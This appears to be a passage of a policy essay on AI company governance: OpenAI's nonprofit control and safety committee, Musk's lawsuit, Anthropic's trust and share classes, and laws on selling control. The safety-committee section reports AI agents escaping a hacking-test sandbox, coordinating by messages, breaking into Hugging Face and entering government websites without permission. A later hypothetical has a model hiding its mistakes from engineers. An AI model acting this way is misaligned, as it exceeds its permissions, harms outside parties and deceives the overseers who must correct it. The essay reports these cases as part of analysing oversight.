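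The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's board give up its special shares, which would end the nonprofit's rights to appoint directors and approve sales. California would presumably receive notice because the surrender would amount to a change of control, though the memorandum does not list surrender by name. Charity law would still apply, so the nonprofit's directors would need to show that humanity was better off without their control, and an attorney general who disagreed could sue them.

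### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, first sued the company in 2024. He claimed that he had given the money for charitable purposes and that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by building a profitable business on it. He also accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he wanted more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone.

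OpenAI answered that Musk's gifts came with no promise to remain a nonprofit, that a nonprofit board still ran it, and that Musk himself had once pushed for a for-profit company that he would control. It also argued that he had sued too late, and only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Judges normally decide breach-of-trust claims, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked a nine-person jury only for advice. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed the case. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI had started its for-profit arm in 2019, and the jury found that Musk knew as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained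 of.

So the court never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether the 2025 restructuring was consistent with the nonprofit's purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports the testimony of two legal scholars, New York University's Daniel Hemel and Harvard's John Coates. Neither saw a problem with the for-profit arm, which had generated some $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. That gain would be a good answer to a claim that OpenAI had squandered its assets, but a weaker one to a claim that it had changed its purpose, because the Buck shares had also multiplied in value and the court still kept the money in Marin.

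Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but in the summer IBTimes Australia still described this as a promise. xAI had by then filed an appeal against OpenAI, but it concerned trade secrets. Even if Musk wins his appeal, the court may rule only that he sued in time and send everything else back for another trial.

His delay does not bind the state. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets. For the creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm, that period would run until 2029. The attorney general has agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, on the condition that OpenAI gave him accurate and complete information, and he reserved his rights.

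### The safety committee's record

The Safety and Security Committee is the part of the nonprofit with the most direct say over OpenAI's models. In 2024 The Decoder listed four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Altman had left the committee earlier that year. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a problem. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

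Kolter had to testify under oath at Musk's trial, where he said that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He also said that on many other occasions a release had waited while staff answered the committee's questions. This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real power. Kolter did not name the models in the quoted testimony, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays prevented anything serious.

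A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from the closed system in which OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

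Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI announced afterwards that the committee would oversee its review. The models involved were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. But the memorandum also lets the committee require other precautions, and its oversight covers model development as well as release. The committee could probably have demanded that the tests stop if somebody had told it about the crashed server.

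OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new security rules were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains these decisions by citing the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, and does not mention the committee. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

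On 28 September OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised actions along the way. Jain works for the company rather than the committee, and OpenAI has not publicly indicated whether the committee asked for the delay, approved it or simply heard about it.

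These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up some speed for safety in 2026, but not that the nonprofit made it do so. If managers chose to pause, they can choose not to when a rival is about to release something better. An order from the committee would have been evidence of a separate check on them.

The committee's role in OpenAI's written rules is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the document calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, but a model called Astra reached that level for hacking first. The company had acknowledged in August that the rules needed rewriting.

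The committee depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it about problems like these. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, but the committee could reasonably use its powers to ask to see the investigation, whichever side it came to believe.

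### Two directors of their own

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the PBC's. The other directors had to supervise decisions they had helped to make. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put both of them on the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. In September the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Until 2021 he had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He sits on the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, and may attend the PBC's board meetings but not vote. He also advises the federal centre that evaluates AI models, but has withdrawn from its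 work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations.

Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment meets that condition about a month early. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter. The more natural reading is that this covers anyone on the nonprofit's board when the year ends, though someone could read it as a promise to move an existing director off the PBC's board.

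Christiano is unlikely to flatter the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by results it can verify. But he and Kolter are a small minority of the full board. If the board had to vote on replacing a PBC director who ignored the committee, that director's own colleagues would hold most of the votes.

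### What a share offering would change

OpenAI is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's control comes from its Class N shares, not its percentage of the company, so a public sale would not in itself end that control. If the PBC issued new shares equal to a tenth of its existing shares, the nonprofit's 26% would fall to 23.6% (26 ÷ 110), but it would still appoint every director. OpenAI could not give the new shareholders votes for directors without the nonprofit's approval. Reducing the rights of the Class N shares would also require notice to California.

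But many more investors would be able to sue once OpenAI was listed. To enforce a private PBC's balancing duty, investors need 2% of its shares, which was worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reported in May. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Investors could then sue if they thought OpenAI was neglecting its mission or its profit. OpenAI would defend itself against a claim about profit by calling the disputed decision a matter of safety or security, where profit does not count. The courts might then have to define "safety" and "security", because the memorandum does not.

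A listing could also make public the contract that gives the safety committee its right to approve the PBC's decisions. OpenAI has not published this contract, but American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their important contracts, and this may well be one of them.

Altman has proposed giving the U.S. government 5% of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not revealed whether those shares would be new or would come from existing holders, including the nonprofit. If they all came out of the nonprofit's original 26%, the nonprofit would lose almost a fifth of its stake, and its directors would have to explain how the gift served humanity.

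### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Critics doubt that two boards with nearly the same members can check each other. Some of those members have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Obsolete describes similar concerns about three longer-serving directors, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. California required most of the PBC's directors to be independent but let the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, which the PBC's compliance officer helps teach.

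The nonprofit also has few people to supervise the PBC. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff who oversee the PBC, and by September 2026 the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The safety committee's members are part-time. At Musk's trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do safety research. He replied that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit doesn't need its own laboratory, but if its chairman thinks of it mainly as a source of grants, it may not look very hard for mistakes at the company.

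The attorneys general answer that the original plan would have left the nonprofit with no control at all. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis & Company to examine the revised plan. She said OpenAI's commitments would keep its mission ahead of profit on safety, and that she and California's Rob Bonta had a continuing duty to hold the company to them. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the two had already written to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. No attorney general could send Pellworth such a letter, because Pellworth has no charitable mission.

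Some critics accept part of this answer. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected. He is less worried about the overlap between the boards because the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission, and an attorney general can enforce that duty. Page Hedley, who helped organise the Not for Private Gain letters, welcomed the safety rule and the committee's power to halt a release.

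The critics' case is stronger on practice than on law. The nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors at any time, and the two delays that Kolter described suggest that managers listen to his committee. But there is no publicly known case since the restructuring in which the nonprofit overruled the company on something the company badly wanted. The last time its board tried, in 2023, it lost within a week. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, could settle some of the doubt by describing what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face, though the memorandum does not require OpenAI to include that.

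## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. Anthropic is not a charity, so unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, it has no attorney general overseeing charitable assets. The trust owns a single share with no claim on profits, and does not own Claude or its weights. The trustees must use the share's votes for a stated purpose. When Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust but also gave its founders a special share.

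### A trust with no beneficiaries

Most private trusts are for particular people. If an aunt holds a field in trust for her niece and keeps the rent, the niece can take her to court. A purpose trust, such as one that keeps the field for an old horse to graze for the rest of its life, has no beneficiary who can sue if the aunt sells the grass to a neighbour.

English judges therefore refused to uphold purpose trusts, with a few exceptions for animals and tombs. Viscount Astor had put nearly all the shares of the company behind *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, into a trust whose purposes included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the High Court held the trust void because its purposes were vague and nobody could enforce them. Charitable trusts avoid the enforcement problem because the attorney general can enforce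 them.

Delaware has relaxed the old rule by statute, so a trust there can serve a purpose that is not charitable. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's description of its trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware's common law, with the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Humanity would gain if the trustees did their job well, but no member of the public is a beneficiary with a right to sue.

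The trust agreement lets two parties enforce it: Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. The trustees are supposed to restrain these same parties, so neither would have much reason to complain if the trustees became lax and let the company do as it liked. A stockholder is more likely to sue because the trustees were too strict. That stockholder might have an argument, since John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, wrote that the trustees must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission.

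### The design of 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It was to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit three years later. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor the public choose them.

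Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, for the trustees to hold. The stock let them elect one director at first and more as time passed and the company raised money, until they could elect a majority. By October 2026 they could fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four was vacant, and they had given the others to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

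The designers called the trust an experiment and included a failsafe that allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained power, since the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more would be at stake.

Anthropic did not announce what those majorities were, and they do not seem to be in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and its classes of stock. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) examined the version in force shortly before the listing and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to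 dismantle the trust against the trustees' wishes must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. Six companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

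The listed company has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% on general matters |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
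| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Election and removal of most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |

Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore decide any general vote, even if every other stockholder opposes them. Issuing new Class A shares does not dilute their power. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A proposal that Class A holders favoured by 60 to 40 would then pass.

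The seven founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same voting power. The founders have promised to give away most of the money while keeping the votes, which reverses the remedy that Locke's distinction suggested for heirs.

Anthropic justified this in its draft prospectus by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A steward looks after something for someone else, but Delaware law generally lets controlling stockholders vote as they please, provided they do not use their control to cheat the minority. The founders have much more freedom than the trustees, who have to justify their votes by the trust's purpose.

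The founders' power is not permanent. If fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. This is better than the arrangement that would let Pellworth's founder leave 60% of the votes to his daughter. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms. A hostile buyer might then need several years to replace even the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect.

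Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it ends or passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. The Standard reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would keep their usual balancing duty, but no trustees could replace them.

### When the trustees want to stop a release

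Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that writes software far better than anything its rivals sell. In testing, the model sometimes hid its mistakes from the engineers. The trustees want to delay its release by six months. The founders think the safeguards are good enough, and most stockholders want the revenue.

The trustees cannot vote on the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Indian business channel NDTV Profit. Only the board can do that, so the trustees have to act through it.

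The trust alone chooses three of Anthropic's seven directors, one short of a majority, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders' votes decide another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

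The founders' influence over the committee depends partly on the trust. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. This gives a founder a say over one of the outside trustees' seats.

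If the founders' three directors all favour the release, the outcome depends on the other four.

| How the other four vote | Result | What the trustees can do next |
|---|---|---|
| All four oppose the release | 4–3 against | Nothing more, because they have won |
| The trust's three oppose it, but the seventh supports it | 4–3 for | Ask the nominating committee to let them remove the seventh |
| One of the trust's three supports it, and the rest oppose it | 4–3 for | Replace that director and hope for another vote |
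| The trust's three oppose it, and the seventh seat is empty | 3–3 | Fill the seat, if the committee agrees |

A tie would probably favour the founders. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing allowed the chief executive to break a tie. If that rule still applies, Amodei could approve the release while the trust and the committee argued over a nominee.

Replacing a director also takes time, so Anthropic might launch the model before the new director's first meeting. It could withdraw the model later, because customers use it over the internet, but that would not undo a cyberattack that had already happened. The new director also might not vote as the trustees hoped, because directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh competing interests themselves and cannot simply take orders from the people who appointed them.

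If four directors did vote to delay, a court would probably respect their decision. The MPower ruling on public benefit corporations supports this view, and NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The directors would still face financial pressure. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter pace, the company would take in about $68 billion over that year. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to wait six months, but its managers would have a strong argument against waiting.

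The stockholders could try to pressure the directors by passing a resolution in favour of the release. If the founders and 80% of Class A backed it, it would pass with about 90% of the votes. But in Delaware the board manages the business, so the resolution would ordinarily be only advice. The stockholders also could not remove the directors whom the trust had chosen.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through Class E, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most say have therefore promised to give money away, but they still work for Anthropic, and their charities will receive more if the stock price rises. If the founders and employees both wanted the release, the trustees could lose even if every director on their side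 of the board supported them.

The founders could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. If five of the seven left, and leaving the company also meant leaving Founder LLC, the founders would lose their special share within about eighteen months. The trustees would then gain power over a company that had lost most of its founders.

### Whether the trust is powerless

Critics have suspected for years that the trust had little real power, because Anthropic had not disclosed how stockholders could override it. As the listing approached, these critics turned to the structure described in the prospectus. In *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, published in Fortune, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argued that Anthropic's mission needs mechanisms to support it. Head Topics reports that he also thinks the trust has only a limited ability to hold the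 company to account on matters such as safety. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back.

The trustees also need to know when to object. In October 2026, one of the five seats was vacant. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs advises the government on national security, and all four have experience weighing expert advice. But none is known mainly for AI safety research, so they would depend on others to tell them if a model had concealed its mistakes. OpenAI's safety committee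 depends on OpenAI's staff in much the same way.

The trust's designers can also defend the override, because trustees who choose their own successors may turn out to be foolish or captured by some cause, and no voter or investor can remove them. Without the override, they would have the unchecked power of Pettit's kind master. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2023 that it was trying something new and was not ready to recommend the trust to other companies.

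This is a good argument for having some way to correct the trustees, but not for giving that power to the people they supervise. American law treats a trust that its maker can cancel at will much like the maker's own property, since the trustee has to do what the maker wants. Anthropic's founders cannot cancel the trust at will, because they need the employees' support. The trust would be more independent if they also needed the approval of a judge, who would have no stake in the release and would have to give reasons.

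The prospectus answers some of the critics' questions. The trust's right to elect a majority no longer depends on future dates or fundraising, its share has no expiry date, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company's success. But the prospectus also confirms some of the critics' fears, since the trustees have no direct power over a release and the founders can block changes to the fourth seat. Anthropic says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Judges would therefore have no close parallel to guide them if the two sides disagreed.

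### A pledge that the company could rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included an important pledge to pause if the company could not make a model adequately safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, while the trust was in place. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers might overtake it.

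Under the policy's amendment rules, the board made the decision after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a right to advise on the rewrite but not to veto it. If they advised against it, they have not made that advice public. They could also have responded by replacing directors. Hastings, whom they had appointed in 2025, was still on the board in October 2026, so they did not remove him over the rewrite, however he voted.

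A trustee has less freedom to change the terms that bind her. Suppose the father's deed forbids the aunt to plough the field. All the neighbours plough theirs and earn twice as much, and she comes to think the ban is a mistake. Unless the deed lets her amend it, or beneficiaries who are able to consent all agree, she has to go to court and show that something the father did not foresee would defeat his purpose.

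Courts sometimes agree to such requests. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer left shares in the company that published the New York *World* in trust for his family, and his will forbade the trustees to sell them. By 1931 the paper was losing so much money that the trustees asked a New York court to let them sell the shares. The judge agreed, reasoning that Pulitzer's main aim had been to provide for his family and that he would not have wanted the ban to ruin them.

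Anthropic might have won a similar case by arguing that the pledge no longer served humanity if a pause would only let a worse developer take the lead. But a judge would have asked for evidence that rivals would overtake Anthropic, and whether a shorter pause or a narrower pledge might work. Someone would also have had to argue against the change, which is difficult in a purpose trust unless the deed or the court appoints a person to do it. In fact, Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, although it stood to gain commercially from the change.

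The trust's purpose alone could not have settled the matter, because an honest trustee could believe either that "responsible" development required a pause or that it required keeping up with careless rivals. To bind the company, Anthropic would have had to put the pledge in the certificate or the trust agreement, specify the test a model must pass, and require the trustees' written consent to any exception. The failsafe would then matter even more, because founders and employees who could overrule the trustees might also remove that protection.

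When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until it was confident they were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The promise and this reading are compatible if Amodei meant only that the company would delay an unsafe model, not that it would hold back its research in general. But he made the promise in a message marking the listing, and the board can drop it, as it dropped the earlier pledge to pause, unless Anthropic writes it into the certificate or the trust agreement.

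## Limits on transfer: sale, merger, seizure and release of the weights

Anthropic's board could drop the company's pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. A sale can end such a pledge just as easily, because the buyer never made it. If a developer held control of its system in trust, it could not sell that control for its own gain, whoever took over would owe the same duties, and someone other than the seller would have to approve the sale. American law already places similar limits on some sellers, but few of those limits apply to AI developers.

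### How a trust follows the property

A trustee who holds a field for a child may sell it if the trust deed or the general law gives her that power, and the proceeds then belong to the child. She may not buy the field herself, even at a fair price, unless the deed or a court allows it, and she may not sell her position as trustee. In *Sugden v Crossland* (1856), an English trustee took £75 to retire and appoint the man who paid him. The court cancelled the appointment and treated the £75 as part of the trust fund.

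After a proper sale, the farmer who buys the field owes the child nothing, because the trust now covers the sale money instead. This rule would not work for an AI system held for the public, because a hospital that relies on the system to read scans needs the system rather than the money. A trust over Pellworth's system would therefore have to bind the buyer too, which would make the sale more like a change of trustee.

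If the aunt sells the field when she has no right to, a buyer who knew about the trust, or would have discovered it by making the usual checks, must hold the field for the child. An honest buyer who paid for the field and had no way of knowing about the trust can keep it, and the child has to recover the money from her aunt. Someone who receives the field as a gift has to give it back even if he was honest, because he paid nothing for it.

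The conglomerate that wants to buy Pellworth could not claim it was unaware of a trust written into Pellworth's charter, because its lawyers would read the charter before the sale. Copies of the weights are a harder case. Suppose an engineer sells a copy to a start-up that believes he had permission. Under federal trade secret law, a buyer is generally liable for acquiring a secret only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. By the time the start-up learns the truth, it may have passed on copies of its own. A public register of AI systems held on trust would make it harder for buyers to claim they did not know, but it would not get the copies back.

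A trust that restricted only the sale of the weights would also fail to cover a sale of Pellworth's shares. Pellworth would remain the trustee, but the conglomerate would choose Pellworth's directors, so the trust would have to cover changes in who controls the company.

### Who owns the price of control

Buyers usually pay more for shares that carry control of a company. In 1929 the family and associates of the late Marcus Loew sold a controlling block of shares in his cinema company to a firm dominated by the film producer William Fox, for nearly double the market price. A small shareholder sued to make the sellers give the extra money to the company. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means sided with the shareholder, arguing that the power that comes with control belongs to the company, so any payment for it should go into the company's treasury. Someone who owns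 a third of the shares has paid for a third of the profits, and when he sells control he also charges for command of other people's capital.

An American court came close to this view in a dispute over steel during the Korean War. C. Russell Feldmann was chairman and president of Newport Steel, and he and his family were its dominant shareholders. In August 1950, when steel was scarce, he sold about 37% of the shares to a group of manufacturers who wanted a reliable supply. They paid $20 a share, although the market price had never exceeded $12 and the book value was $17.03. Feldmann had his directors resign, and the buyers' nominees took their seats.

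In *Perlman v. Feldmann* (1955), the Second Circuit disagreed with a trial judge who had thought $20 a share was a fair price for Feldmann's controlling block of Newport stock. The court found no fraud or looting, but it held that the power to decide who got Newport's steel was valuable during a shortage, and that Feldmann owed the company his loyalty when he used that power. Newport could have profited from the shortage, because customers had been giving it interest-free advances in return for promises of steel. Judge Thomas Swan argued, in what Polster's *Corporations* (1956) called a "vigorous dissent", that the power to choose directors comes with owning enough shares, so a seller may charge for it.

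The case then went back to the trial court to calculate the premium. In *Perlman v. Feldmann* (D. Conn. 1957), the judge valued the shares at $14.67 each without control over the steel, which made the premium $5.33 a share, or about $2.13 million for the 398,927 shares sold. The other shareholders owned 63% of the company, so Feldmann's group owed them 63% of the premium, or $1.34 million, plus interest. The manufacturers who now owned the other 37% received none of it, and neither did any customer who could no longer get steel.

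Most courts let a controlling shareholder keep the premium a buyer pays for control. In *Zetlin v. Hanson Holdings* (1979), New York's highest court allowed the sellers of 44% of a company to keep the $15 a share they had received when the market price was $7.38. The main exceptions are fraud, taking an opportunity that belongs to the company, and selling to a buyer who the seller has reason to suspect plans to loot the company.

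The law treats selling directorships alone differently from selling them with a block of shares. Herbert Yates, the president of Republic Pictures, agreed in 1957 to sell 28.3% of its shares for $8 each, about $2 above the market price. The contract let the buyer require eight of the fourteen directors to resign one after another, so that its nominees could replace them. Yates refused to complete the sale, and when the buyer sued, he argued that the contract was illegal. In the Second Circuit's *Essex Universal Corporation v. Yates* (1962), the three judges wrote separately but agreed that the clause was not illegal on its face.

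Chief Judge Edward Lumbard, writing only for himself in this part of his opinion, explained that nobody may sell management control without enough shares to carry it, because managers hold that control for the stockholders. Company law therefore already bans the bare sale of an office, as Britain eventually did with army commissions, but a seller can avoid the ban by including enough shares. Lumbard defended allowing such sales by arguing that easy transfers of control usually benefit the economy. A better manager can replace a worse one only if the present controller agrees to sell, and he may refuse if he has to share the premium paid for control.

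A share in Pellworth costs $500, which is 25 times its yearly dividend of $20. Suppose the conglomerate gives up on buying the whole company and offers the founder $1,100 for each of his 15 million shares, which carry 60% of the votes. He would receive $16.5 billion, $9 billion more than the market price. The holders of the other 100 million shares would get no offer.

| Rule | Who gets the $9 billion premium |
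|---|---|
| The majority rule, which fits the proprietary view | The founder keeps all of it |
| *Perlman*, if a court applied it here | The other shareholders get $7.83 billion, and the founder keeps $1.17 billion |
| Berle's rule | Pellworth's treasury gets all of it |
| A trust for the public | The trust's purposes get all of it, if the trust allows the sale |

Under Berle's rule, the conglomerate would indirectly get back $1.17 billion of its own money, because it would own 13% of Pellworth after the sale. The trial court in *Perlman* avoided this by paying the other shareholders directly. Both approaches give the money to investors and none to the hospitals that are about to lose their service.

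The founder can collect a premium only if his shares keep their ten votes each after the sale. Many charters convert such shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. Under such a charter, the conglomerate would get only 13% of the votes and have little reason to pay $1,100. The conversion rule can remove much of the premium without a lawsuit.

### What officials must approve already

Under the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions*, nobody may transfer a radio or television licence, or control of a company that holds one, unless the FCC finds that the transfer would serve the public interest. But the FCC may not consider whether some other buyer would serve it better. From 1945 to 1949 the FCC made sellers advertise for rival bidders, and in 1952 Congress ruled out such comparisons. An AI regulator with the same powers could reject the conglomerate's offer for Pellworth if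 the sale would not serve the public interest, but not on the ground that the other buyer was better.

The U.S. Code's *Inalienability of licenses* similarly bars anyone from transferring a nuclear licence, even indirectly, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has full information, finds that the transfer complies with the atomic energy law, and consents in writing. For licences to handle uranium and thorium ore, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inalienability of licenses* requires the transfer application to identify the new holder and describe its technical and financial qualifications. Officials could also ask whether the buyer of an AI system has the engineers to keep the weights secure and the money to keep the system running, which is easier to judge than what benefits humanity.

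Two other kinds of review already apply to AI developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that give foreigners control of an American business, and some smaller foreign stakes in sensitive businesses. The President can block a deal that threatens national security. Merger law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. If the conglomerate is American and does not compete with Pellworth, it could probably pass both reviews and still close the hospital service.

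| Approval | Main test | Sale of Pellworth to the conglomerate | Licence of the weights | Hiring most of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast licence | Public interest | Not covered, unless Pellworth holds a radio licence | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nuclear licence | Compliance with atomic energy law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign investment | National security | Not covered if the buyer is American | Seldom covered without a stake in the business | Seldom covered |
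| Merger control | Competition | Covered | Sometimes, mainly if the licence is exclusive | Sometimes, if the business moves with the staff |

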